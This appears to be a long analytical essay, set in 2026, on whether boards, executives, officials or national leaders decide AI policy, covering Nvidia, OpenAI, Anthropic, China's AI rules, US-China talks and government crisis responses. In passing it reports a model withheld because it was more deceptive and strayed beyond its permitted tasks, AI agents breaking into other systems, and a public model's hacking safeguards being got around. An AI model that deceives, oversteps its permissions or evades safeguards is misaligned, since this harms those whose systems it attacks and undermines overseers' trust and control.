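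Huang's job changed slightly when he returned to Nvidia. Jones, the first person to chair the company's board, remains chair. A new committee of independent directors oversees export controls and national security, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee instead of to Huang. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that the inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang is continuing.

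The directors may still have to defend their reversal. On December 3 Huang told senators he had not reported the relationship at the centre of the inquiry to the board, and the committee's Republican chairman said he was willing to subpoena the directors, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). One analyst quoted in CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* thought the hearing had raised doubts about how long the reinstatement would last.

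### What the share price can show

Nvidia's shares rose by about 31% on the day Huang returned, which added nearly $1 trillion to the company's value. Other share price movements that month make it hard to estimate from this rise how much Huang himself is worth to the company.

| Date | News | Nvidia shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | The company announces the resignation | Down 4.3% to $166.19, after falling as much as 14% | Rivals AMD and Broadcom up more than 4% |
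| November 16 | A general fall in AI shares | Down 4.1% | Index of chipmakers down 5.3% |
| November 23 | The company announces the reinstatement | Up about 31% to $165.05 | S&P 500 up 4.7%, Nasdaq up 6.5% |

If Huang's presence were worth 31%, his departure should have cost much more than 4.3%. Part of the explanation is that prices respond only to the part of the news that investors did not expect:

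Change in price = (1 − probability investors already gave the news) × (value per share with Huang − value without him)

The price fell by about $7.50 on November 12. Shortly before the announcement, one Nvidia shareholder had said that the market was starting to treat a company without Huang as the likely outcome. The fall implies that Huang was worth about $38 a share if investors already thought his departure 80% likely, or $15 if they thought it only 50% likely. The price rose by about $39 on November 23, which implies a value of $39 if nobody expected him back and $49 if investors had given his return a 20% chance. The estimates from the two days are consistent under some of these assumptions and differ by a factor of three under others, and no one recorded what investors believed.

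Other events were also moving the price. Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026) reported that AI shares had been weak since the midterm elections because investors feared tighter regulation. The Straits Times' *US stocks close sharply lower on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results* (2026) gave figures showing that Nvidia fell by less than chipmakers as a group on November 16. The market then recovered on the day of the reinstatement. If Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the S&P 500, the market's 4.7% rise would account for about 9 of the 31 points, though this is an overestimate because Nvidia's own jump helped lift the index. If Nvidia makes up about 5% of the S&P 500, it contributed about 1.5 of those 4.7 points. Relief about Huang probably lifted other AI companies too.

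On November 23, investors learned at the same time that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and that the president was willing to protect the company. Either piece of news would have raised the share price even if someone else had been running the company.

The price also fails the person test, because it doesn't reflect a comparison between Huang and any particular alternative. Months before the crisis, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* (2026) had pointed out that nobody was lined up to replace him. The finance chief was filling in and the search had barely begun, so part of the jump reflects relief that the uncertainty was over. A company with a good deputy ready would have seen a smaller fall and a smaller recovery, even if its chief executive were just as talented.

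A share price also measures only expected returns to shareholders. Huang's lobbying of Trump on chip sales is valuable to them whether or not it makes good policy. The jump does show that investors preferred Nvidia with Huang, on the terms announced that morning, to Nvidia searching for a new chief executive. Directors who answer to shareholders could have reached the same conclusion without a call from the White House.

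### A shelved model and an open letter

Disputes over who should be chief executive are rare, but decisions about releasing models come up every few weeks, and in at least one of them a company's tests seem to have mattered more than anyone's position. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the head of safety, Saachi Jain, gave that reason publicly. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

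OpenAI's decision not to release the model after it failed its tests is good evidence that a test can stop a commercial product. It's weaker evidence that a test can stop a release the chief executive wants, since Altman is not known to have wanted this one. He had publicly backed a slowdown two weeks earlier, and releasing the model would have been embarrassing. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, because it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by mid-November.

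Written standards for releasing models probably make the choice of chief executive matter less. An executive who wants to release a model can say that the test results are ambiguous if the company hasn't written down which results should block a release. Once it has, the executive has to overrule a result that dozens of employees have seen. Those employees could resist together, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they threatened to quit over the board's firing of Sam Altman. A test may therefore restrain a chief executive more than a board does, provided that the executive cannot quietly rewrite the standard.

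Employees have also tried to influence policy publicly. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. About six and a half weeks later, Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title and began the round of calls for a slowdown.

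The letter may have encouraged Amodei, or shown him that his staff would support a slower pace. The timing alone doesn't establish either, because he had been worried about the same problem for years. By early December the employees did not have the policy they had asked for.

In 2023 a smaller group of roughly 730 people had defeated a board in days. They all worked for one company, were ready to leave, and wanted something its directors could grant at once. The signatories of the 2026 letter worked for competing companies, did not threaten to resign, and wanted something only governments could provide. Employees seem to have the most power over decisions their own employer can make alone, including whether to release a model.

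### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some companies have tried to restrain their future leaders by adopting rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy in which it promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause even if others did not, arguing that the world might end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

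That is the reasoning of the assurance game, in which slowing down is worthwhile only if rivals are likely to do the same. It may be correct, but Anthropic already knew about its rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and it dropped the promise before it had to stop because of it.

The company's leaders could make this change because the policy allowed the board, after consulting the trust, to approve amendments proposed by the chief executive. A rule that a company can amend itself binds the company only as long as its leaders agree with it. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and explain changes to their safety plans, but it doesn't prevent them from weakening those plans.

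It is less clear what the episode shows about Amodei and his board. Directors may approve a change because they are persuaded by it or because they think resistance is pointless, and the vote would look the same either way. A defender of the company could add that withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it under pressure.

Nine months later Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no rule required it to. The leaders who had removed an obligation to pause then chose to pause, which suggests that they made the decision both times. This will reassure people who trust those leaders, but not people who want protection from their successors.

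When Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and release of its models for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). This promise is broader than the 2023 one and much harder to break, because it sets no threshold an outsider could check.

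Breaking the earlier promise has hurt Anthropic's reputation. On November 18 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. This did not discourage investors. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the shares closed 17% above their offer price the next day, and the company had raised more than $100 billion.

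Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion falls due within 12 months. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. A six-week delay in training would hardly affect its ability to meet these commitments, but a year without a new model might. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 partly because their company needed Microsoft's money and computers, and Anthropic now depends on far more outside capital.

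### Evidence that would settle the question

None of these cases shows a board and a chief executive in open disagreement about a model. The most useful evidence would be a release that the chief executive wanted but the board, OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust stopped. The decision would have to hold for some months, while rivals released their own models and employees had time to object. A chief executive who released a model over a committee's recorded objection, and kept the job, would be equally strong evidence that chief executives decide.

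Such a confrontation may never happen, even if boards are powerful, because a chief executive who expects a veto will not propose the release. Fried similarly expects trustees to back off when investors are likely to revolt. To detect this influence, researchers would need to see the safety committee's papers and compare release plans from before and after its meetings.

Boardroom disagreements at Anthropic are more likely to become public now that the company is listed. US securities rules require a public company to disclose within four business days that a director has resigned over a disagreement about its policies. The rule covers Anthropic and Nvidia but not OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares. A test of a board's power could come sooner at Nvidia, where the directors' inquiry is still open. If the inquiry gave them grounds to dismiss Huang and they did so against Trump's wishes,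 it would show an ordinary board resisting both a founder and a president.

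## How far AI policy in China and between China and the US rests on two leaders

China should be the easiest place to confirm that leaders decide AI policy. Xi Jinping heads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, has no term limit, and faces no court or legislature likely to overrule him. Some Americans conclude that Chinese AI rules hardly matter, because Xi and the party can ignore them at will. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, described that argument in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023).

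The argument is roughly right about Xi's powers, but even a leader who can decide anything has to leave most decisions to others. The studies of economic growth are also a reason for caution, because they found the largest effects under autocrats who ruled without a party, and Xi rules through one with about 100 million members.

### How China makes AI rules

The party sets the direction of AI policy, but the lead ministry has changed twice, as Sheehan explains in the interview *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* (Shao, 2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology largely drafted the 2017 national AI plan and, along with the industry ministry, promoted the technology until about 2020. The Cyberspace Administration then took the lead and issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Since 2023 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), a powerful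 economic planning ministry, has coordinated the others.

The 2023 rule on generative AI shows how much officials below the top leadership decide. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how a company must register a model and ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as subversion of the state, before releasing it to the public. The model has to answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Companies and researchers help officials write the technical standards that contain many of the details. In 2022 the regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms, and they learned from years of meetings with the companies they regulated. Xi is unlikely to have chosen the pass mark, but the test is mainly meant to keep chatbots within the party's limits on speech, a goal he has pursued since he took power.

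Scholars contribute by drafting laws before the government does. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) cites China's privacy law as a precedent. Zhang Xinbao, a law professor, led an expert draft in 2019 and took part in the whole legislative process until the law passed in 2021. Scholars can also found institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association to some of the country's leading AI specialists.

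Ordinary people can change the agenda too. In early 2024 Sheehan asked a group of Chinese policy specialists to rank seven risks from AI, and they put the effect on jobs sixth. About a year later, some of them told him that thinking in China had changed greatly. Two of his contacts traced the change to Wuhan, where a taxi company had published an open letter attacking driverless cars and ride-hailing apps. A few days after the letter, one of Baidu's driverless taxis hit a pedestrian, and people argued online about whether AI would take their jobs. Labour authorities have since ruled that a company can't dismiss someone just because AI can do the work.

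None of this required a decision by Xi, although officials noticed the argument partly because the leadership fears unrest. Sheehan's evidence is what a few well-placed people told him, so it can show that the incident mattered to officials but not how much.

### What Xi himself seems to have decided

The NDRC's new role is the best evidence of a choice by China's top leaders. Sheehan was told that in 2023 and 2024 the "top leadership" wanted AI policy to give more weight to growth, because the economy was weak and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind. The signatures on AI regulations, usually from several ministries, partly confirm this. The NDRC had signed none before 2023, when it began to appear second on the list.

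"Top leadership" could mean Xi alone or the seven men on the party's highest committee, which doesn't publish its deliberations. Sheehan says secrecy also hides how the NDRC settles disagreements between ministries. The Cyberspace Administration also serves as the office of a party commission that Xi chairs, so when it acts, outsiders often cannot tell whether it is carrying out his wishes or guessing at them.

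A leader's public appearances are a poor guide to who came up with a policy. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where China and 28 other countries founded an organisation for cooperation on AI. Xi's presence shows that he supported the project, but the premier, Li Qiang, had publicly proposed the organisation a year earlier.

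### The single AI law

China's cabinet, the State Council, planned in both 2023 and 2024 to send a draft AI law to the legislature. Its plan for 2025 mentioned only work on legislation for the healthy development of AI. China has more than half a dozen narrow regulations rather than a single law like the EU's. Officials call this approach "small, fast, flexible".

The leadership's turn towards growth is consistent with this change, since a broad law might have burdened companies. But the AI law was still in the 2024 plan after that turn had begun, and the reported instruction was about how to balance control and growth, which a government can do with one law or several.

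The bureaucratic explanation is more specific. Regulators already had a method that suited them, in which each new rule reused the tools of earlier ones and officials could fill in the details later. A general law would have forced ministries to agree on questions they had been able to avoid. The three scholarly drafts that ChinaFile compares differ even on who should pay when AI causes harm:

- The draft from the China University of Political Science and Law holds the makers of general-purpose models fully liable, alongside the companies that use them, if they knew or should have known about misuse.
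- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft requires providers to prove that they were not at fault.
- Nanjing University's draft divides the cost according to each party's fault, control and contribution to the harm.

If three groups of legal scholars disagree about this, a ministry that promotes industry and one that polices content probably would too. This evidence is circumstantial, and Xi could have ordered the ministries to agree. He may have had no strong opinion on the form of the law, in which case the agencies' preference would have been enough. Another party leader with the same regulators and the same weak economy could easily have postponed the law too.

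The decision may not be final. The scholars hope their drafts will contribute to a future law, and the drafts could influence narrower rules in the meantime.

### American chips

Xi's part in discouraging purchases of American chips is also uncertain, but the effect of the policy is clearer. When Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025, he wrote that Xi had responded positively, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *الرئيس الأمريكي يعطي الضوء الأخضر لتصدير رقائق ذكاء اصطناعي متطورة إلى الصين*. Eleven months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to the country's efforts to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

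Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested edits to the conditions for H200 sales, which they are unlikely to have done if they did not want the chips. Lack of interest among buyers is therefore not a sufficient explanation, and Beijing's discouragement probably passes the action test.

The evidence that it was Xi's personal choice is thin. Only Trump has said that Xi responded positively, and Xi lost nothing by welcoming the permission, since Chinese companies did not have to use it. The public signs of official hostility came from agencies. In July 2025, for instance, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Xi and Trump did not specifically discuss Blackwell chips when they met in South Korea that October. According to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025), the US trade representative said that Nvidia would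 have to talk to Chinese officials itself.

Xi complained to Biden about American export controls in 2024, and China then discouraged its companies from buying the chips the US would sell. These positions are consistent, because a government that fears another cut-off can resent the controls and still want its companies to stop depending on the supplier. The policy has lasted long enough, and involves enough money, that Xi must at least have accepted it, but this doesn't show that he ordered it. After several rounds of American restrictions, almost any Chinese leader would have had reason to favour domestic chips, so on present evidence the general policy probably fails the person test, though its timing and severity might pass.

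### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents' influence is easier to see in dealings between their countries. They met in May, September and November 2026, and each time their governments gave different accounts of what the presidents had said about AI.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | A protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | A "constructive exchange" and an intergovernmental dialogue, with no stated scope |
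| Washington, September 24–25 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents | Xi calls for AI development to stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | Guardrails are good, and humans must be involved in military decisions | The countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The May agreement ended a two-year freeze in official talks on AI risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Bessent said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. On September 20, days before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed trade in New York, and their teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". The state news agency Xinhua disclosed nothing more about AI in its report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related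 issues* (2026), published in China Daily.

The September summit produced the most concrete result, the incident channel, through which each government could warn the other about a serious AI accident. The White House also announced that the next exchange in the dialogue would take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the governments would share, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In mid-November, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

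Even the American account of the two leaders' views on guardrails changed. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke instead of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. These positions are compatible if Xi thinks existing rules are enough, but he didn't say so. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, but he didn't say which ones.

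The wording on military AI has a similar problem. In a television interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A missile defence system that fires automatically would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The Chinese version quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) covers human control of AI in general, with no specific rule for the military. No written statement after the talks included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

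### The nuclear statement of 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Peru on November 16, 2024, they made a much narrower agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before. The promise covered a single decision that most people can recognise, and both governments endorsed it, so they had little room to dispute its meaning later.

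It also came after more preparation. From 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing brought experts together for unofficial talks on AI and national security. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) credits these talks with helping to prepare a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. A contributor to ChinaFile thinks the meeting made no meaningful progress and complains that diplomats, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. But the newsletter that described the two-year freeze credits the meeting with producing the nuclear statement six months later. The timing fits the newsletter's account but doesn't prove it, since the presidents might have agreed on such a simple sentence without the Geneva meeting.

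The statement was probably easy to make because neither country is known to have wanted a computer to decide on a nuclear launch. It is also hard to verify, and its wording would allow a general with a minute to think to approve whatever the software recommends. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, argued in May 2026 that the two countries should add detailed operating rules and bring in other nuclear powers. So at least one Chinese expert still saw the statement as a basis for further agreement after Biden had left office, though little had been added to it by then.

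### Can anyone but a leader open such talks?

Supporters of summits argue that officials in rival governments cannot start a dialogue on AI themselves. An American official who proposes sharing safety methods with China risks looking weak, and a Chinese official who proposes sharing them with the US risks much more serious consequences. A president's backing can protect them. Bessent said the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and Xinhua described the New York trade talks as guided by the two leaders' consensus. Chinese experts had called for a dialogue in January and February 2026, but the governments announced one only when the presidents met.

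This is good evidence that the agreement passes the action test, at least for its timing. It's less clear that the agreement needed these two men in particular. Biden also opened AI talks with Xi, after a summit in California in 2023, and he and Trump agree on little else about AI, so the US side seems to fail the person test. China offers no similar comparison, because Xi was in charge both times. Events also pushed the two governments together in 2026. A month before the Beijing summit, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model capable of hacking, which worried officials in both capitals. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), Bessent said a protocol was possible only because the US was ahead, a condition unrelated to either leader's personality.

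Sceptics reply that nothing binds either country without officials, an agreed text and some way to check compliance. The Diplomat noted that several informal deals between the two countries had collapsed in 2025 because they disagreed about the terms. Vladimir Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the "peace declaration" that he, Trump and Xi issued in Shenzhen, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

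Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts most of this but still thinks the talks are worthwhile. He expects each country to make the most important decisions internally, for its own reasons, and thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. But governments that know nothing about each other's precautions will assume there are none. A long technical conversation makes it fairly obvious whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. In the assurance game, such talks could raise each country's confidence that the other will be careful, even if neither signs anything, or lower it if one delegation has no answers.

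Sheehan also wants to keep the talks apart from bargaining over chips, because a country that adopts safety measures only as a concession will carry them out badly. There is a real risk of mixing the two when the same few people handle both. Bessent leads the American side on both trade and AI, and his counterpart in New York was China's chief trade negotiator.

### What officials would have to do next

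The incident channel would be the easiest result to check. The two governments would have to publish the same definition of an incident and each name an office whose staff can quickly reach both the military and the AI companies. Xiao Qian, another Tsinghua scholar, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose a swarm of agents from an American company broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents did to other systems in 2026. An early call might prevent retaliation, but only if the Chinese officer who answers has reason to believe the caller. Regular practice calls would help, and it would be strong evidence that the channel worked if a government used it to report an embarrassing accident of its own.

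Who takes part in the dialogue will matter more than the communiqué. Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Diplomats cannot do that without engineers. Sharing these methods is also risky, because a test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. Sheehan suggests sharing a technique if it would make a model, say, 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If officials began to make such judgments together, they would be doing something they had not done before the summits.

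To carry out the military promise, each government would have to issue its own orders defining a major operation and specifying what the human must know and be able to stop. A new restriction on a weapon that either military had planned to use would show that the Shenzhen meeting had changed something. Restating the Pentagon's current policy would not, because it has required human judgment over the use of force since 2012.

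Officials would also have to keep meeting when relations worsen. The Geneva talks were the only round of their kind under Biden. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, but Xi still met Trump three days later. That suggests the presidents want to keep talking, but a working dialogue should also continue when they have no summit planned. They are due to meet again in Miami in December. An agreed text on the incident channel at that meeting would be a better sign than another promise to keep humans in control.

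## Does a crisis move decisions into fewer hands?

When the US government responded to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, decisions moved into fewer hands, but cabinet secretaries and security officials seem to have made the most urgent one, with little sign that the president was involved. This partly fits what many people expect, which is that emergencies concentrate power in the president and a few close advisers. If they do, individuals will matter more as AI models become more dangerous, whatever the rules are in calmer times.

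### Why crises might centralise decisions

*Crisis Management* (Boin, 2008), a collection of crisis research, opens with management researchers' definition of a crisis as an unlikely event that could do great damage, has unclear causes, and makes people believe they must decide quickly. Each part of this definition gives a reason to consult fewer people. A severe threat makes delay dangerous, and a short deadline leaves no time for the usual rounds of comment. When an event is a surprise, nobody has written a procedure for it, so people look to whoever has the most authority. If the evidence is secret, only officials with clearance can discuss it. Legislators and judges may also defer, because few of them want to be blamed for blocking a precaution just before a disaster.

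Suppose consulting other agencies would take three days and reduce the chance of a mistake from 40% to 20%. If a mistake would do 50 units of harm, consulting prevents 10 units on average. It is worth doing if each day of delay does 2 units of harm, but not if each day does 5. An official who can impose a temporary measure and consult others while it is in force avoids much of this trade-off. But the daily harm from delay is often a guess, and a leader who wants to decide alone has a reason to overestimate it.

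Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin argued in *Crisis Decision Making: The Centralization Thesis Revisited* (1993) that centralisation is only one of several patterns of decision-making in a crisis. Decisions often move sideways, to the experts or agency that understand the problem, or downward, to local units that can't wait for instructions. For example, a hospital that finds an AI agent attacking its network has to disconnect machines before anyone in Washington hears about the attack.

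Research on small groups has the same difficulty. The threat-rigidity thesis predicts that a crisis narrows control to the powerful members of a group. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* (Xue, 2022) divides this thesis into two competing hypotheses, that the leader dominates or that the expert does. Someone who only counted the people involved in a decision would see centralisation in either case.

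### Critical junctures

Political scientists who study path dependence have a related idea, the critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* describes long periods of institutional stability interrupted by brief phases in which much larger changes are possible. The choices people make in such a phase close off alternatives, like the early draws from Pierson's urn. *Critical junctures* (Capoccia 2016) defines the phase as a period of uncertainty in which the decisions of important actors determine which path an institution takes.

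Capoccia discusses "out-of-winset" outcomes, which are policies that the veto players would not normally accept. In the earlier example of compulsory testing, no rule could pass once a committee that wanted no testing had a veto. After an AI disaster, the committee's members might allow testing for fear of blame, or an official might impose it under another law.

The idea of a critical juncture doesn't imply that power moves to a president, because the important actors may be legislators, judges or agency heads. It can also easily lead to the circular argument that Greenstein warned about, so an analyst needs separate evidence that people had a realistic alternative and considered it. By that standard, a period can be a critical juncture even if nothing changes.

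### Do courts and legislatures give way?

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the strongest claim for executive power, most fully in *The Executive Unbound* (2011). They argue that legislatures and courts lack the information and speed to manage an emergency, and that they yield because they know this. Congress authorised military force within days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2008, about two weeks after the Treasury secretary asked for $700 billion to deal with the financial crisis, Congress approved it. Posner and Vermeule think that public opinion and elections still restrain presidents, but that the law restrains them only weakly.

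In their 2008 example, Congress acted quickly and delegated a great deal, but it also bargained. The House rejected the first version of the financial rescue, and the law that passed had more conditions than the Treasury secretary's three-page request.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a broader test. *The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg 2020) surveyed the legal responses of more than 100 countries in the first months of 2020. It recorded whether each government relied on constitutional emergency powers or on legislation, and what courts, legislatures and regional governments did in response.

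Ginsburg and Versteeg found much more resistance than the theory predicts. Their summary, *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, explains that courts checked whether governments had declared emergencies properly and weighed restrictions on rights against public health. Some courts ordered governments to do more about the virus, and some supervised decisions to postpone elections. Legislatures provided oversight and sometimes passed new laws. Regional governments pushed back even in countries without a federal system.

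This is good evidence that checks on leaders don't disappear in a crisis, but weaker evidence of how much power leaders kept. A court that reviews ten emergency orders and strikes down one is still checking the leader, but it has left nine orders in force.

In the American states, power went to governors first, and other institutions took some of it back when the emergency lasted long enough for them to respond. *Binding the Bound* (Weiss, 2021) describes an unprecedented increase in lawmaking by governors alone, under state laws that gave them virtually all the power to make emergency rules. The highest courts of Wisconsin and Michigan struck down some emergency orders in 2020. Many legislatures later took emergency powers away from governors altogether, which *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) describes as a shortsighted overcorrection.

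Ginsburg and Versteeg point out that a pandemic is an unusual emergency because information about it is spread across a whole country. Thousands of hospitals and local officials can see how many people are ill. When the danger is a new AI model, its developer and a few security agencies may have almost all the evidence, leaving courts, legislatures and states with much less information to act on.

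### The response to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before hackers did. On April 7 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Both men were responsible for a financial system that hackers might attack, though neither man's office regulates AI models.

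Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. After complaints about the dispute, the matter went up to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and she and Bessent met Amodei on April 17. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting that day, he replied, "I have no idea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says*, 2026). He may have been avoiding the question, but if his answer was accurate, the problem reached officials just below the president and not the president himself.

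The White House soon wanted a say in who could use the model. It opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The episode damaged trust, and the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), which draws partly on the Washington Post for this history.

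According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the head of the NSA had said Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during a test. Hardly anyone outside the government could check this claim, so the officials who had seen the test had a great advantage in any argument about what to do.

### The export controls of June 2026

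On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, to the general public. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of the safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and then Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought it up during a call about something else. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a claim that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

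| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 11 | Jassy reports the problem to the White House and Bessent |
| June 12, morning | Bessent, Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others meet |
| June 12, afternoon | Amodei takes part in three calls with senior officials |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are offline for every customer |
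| June 26 | A second letter lets some trusted partners use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | The public begins to regain access to Fable 5 |

The letter prohibited only unlicensed access by foreign nationals. But Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, and the ban also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company therefore shut the models down for everyone less than five hours after the letter arrived. Even the NSA lost access to the model it had been testing, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

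The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials gave it a 90-minute deadline and had never before said they considered Fable a threat. Officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei had refused, according to Fortune (2026). Both accounts can be largely true, since the calls began early in the afternoon on the day the letter arrived.

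They also disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". The government has not published that evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether a few more days of consultation would have been dangerous.

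Restoring access took much longer than removing it. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by June 14, but the talks were deadlocked two days later. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible with current methods. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic made security commitments that included proactively looking for risks and cooperating with the government, according to DW. The government had probably settled for faster detection of problems instead of perfect safeguards.

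### A legal basis that no court examined

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

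According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two sources of authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

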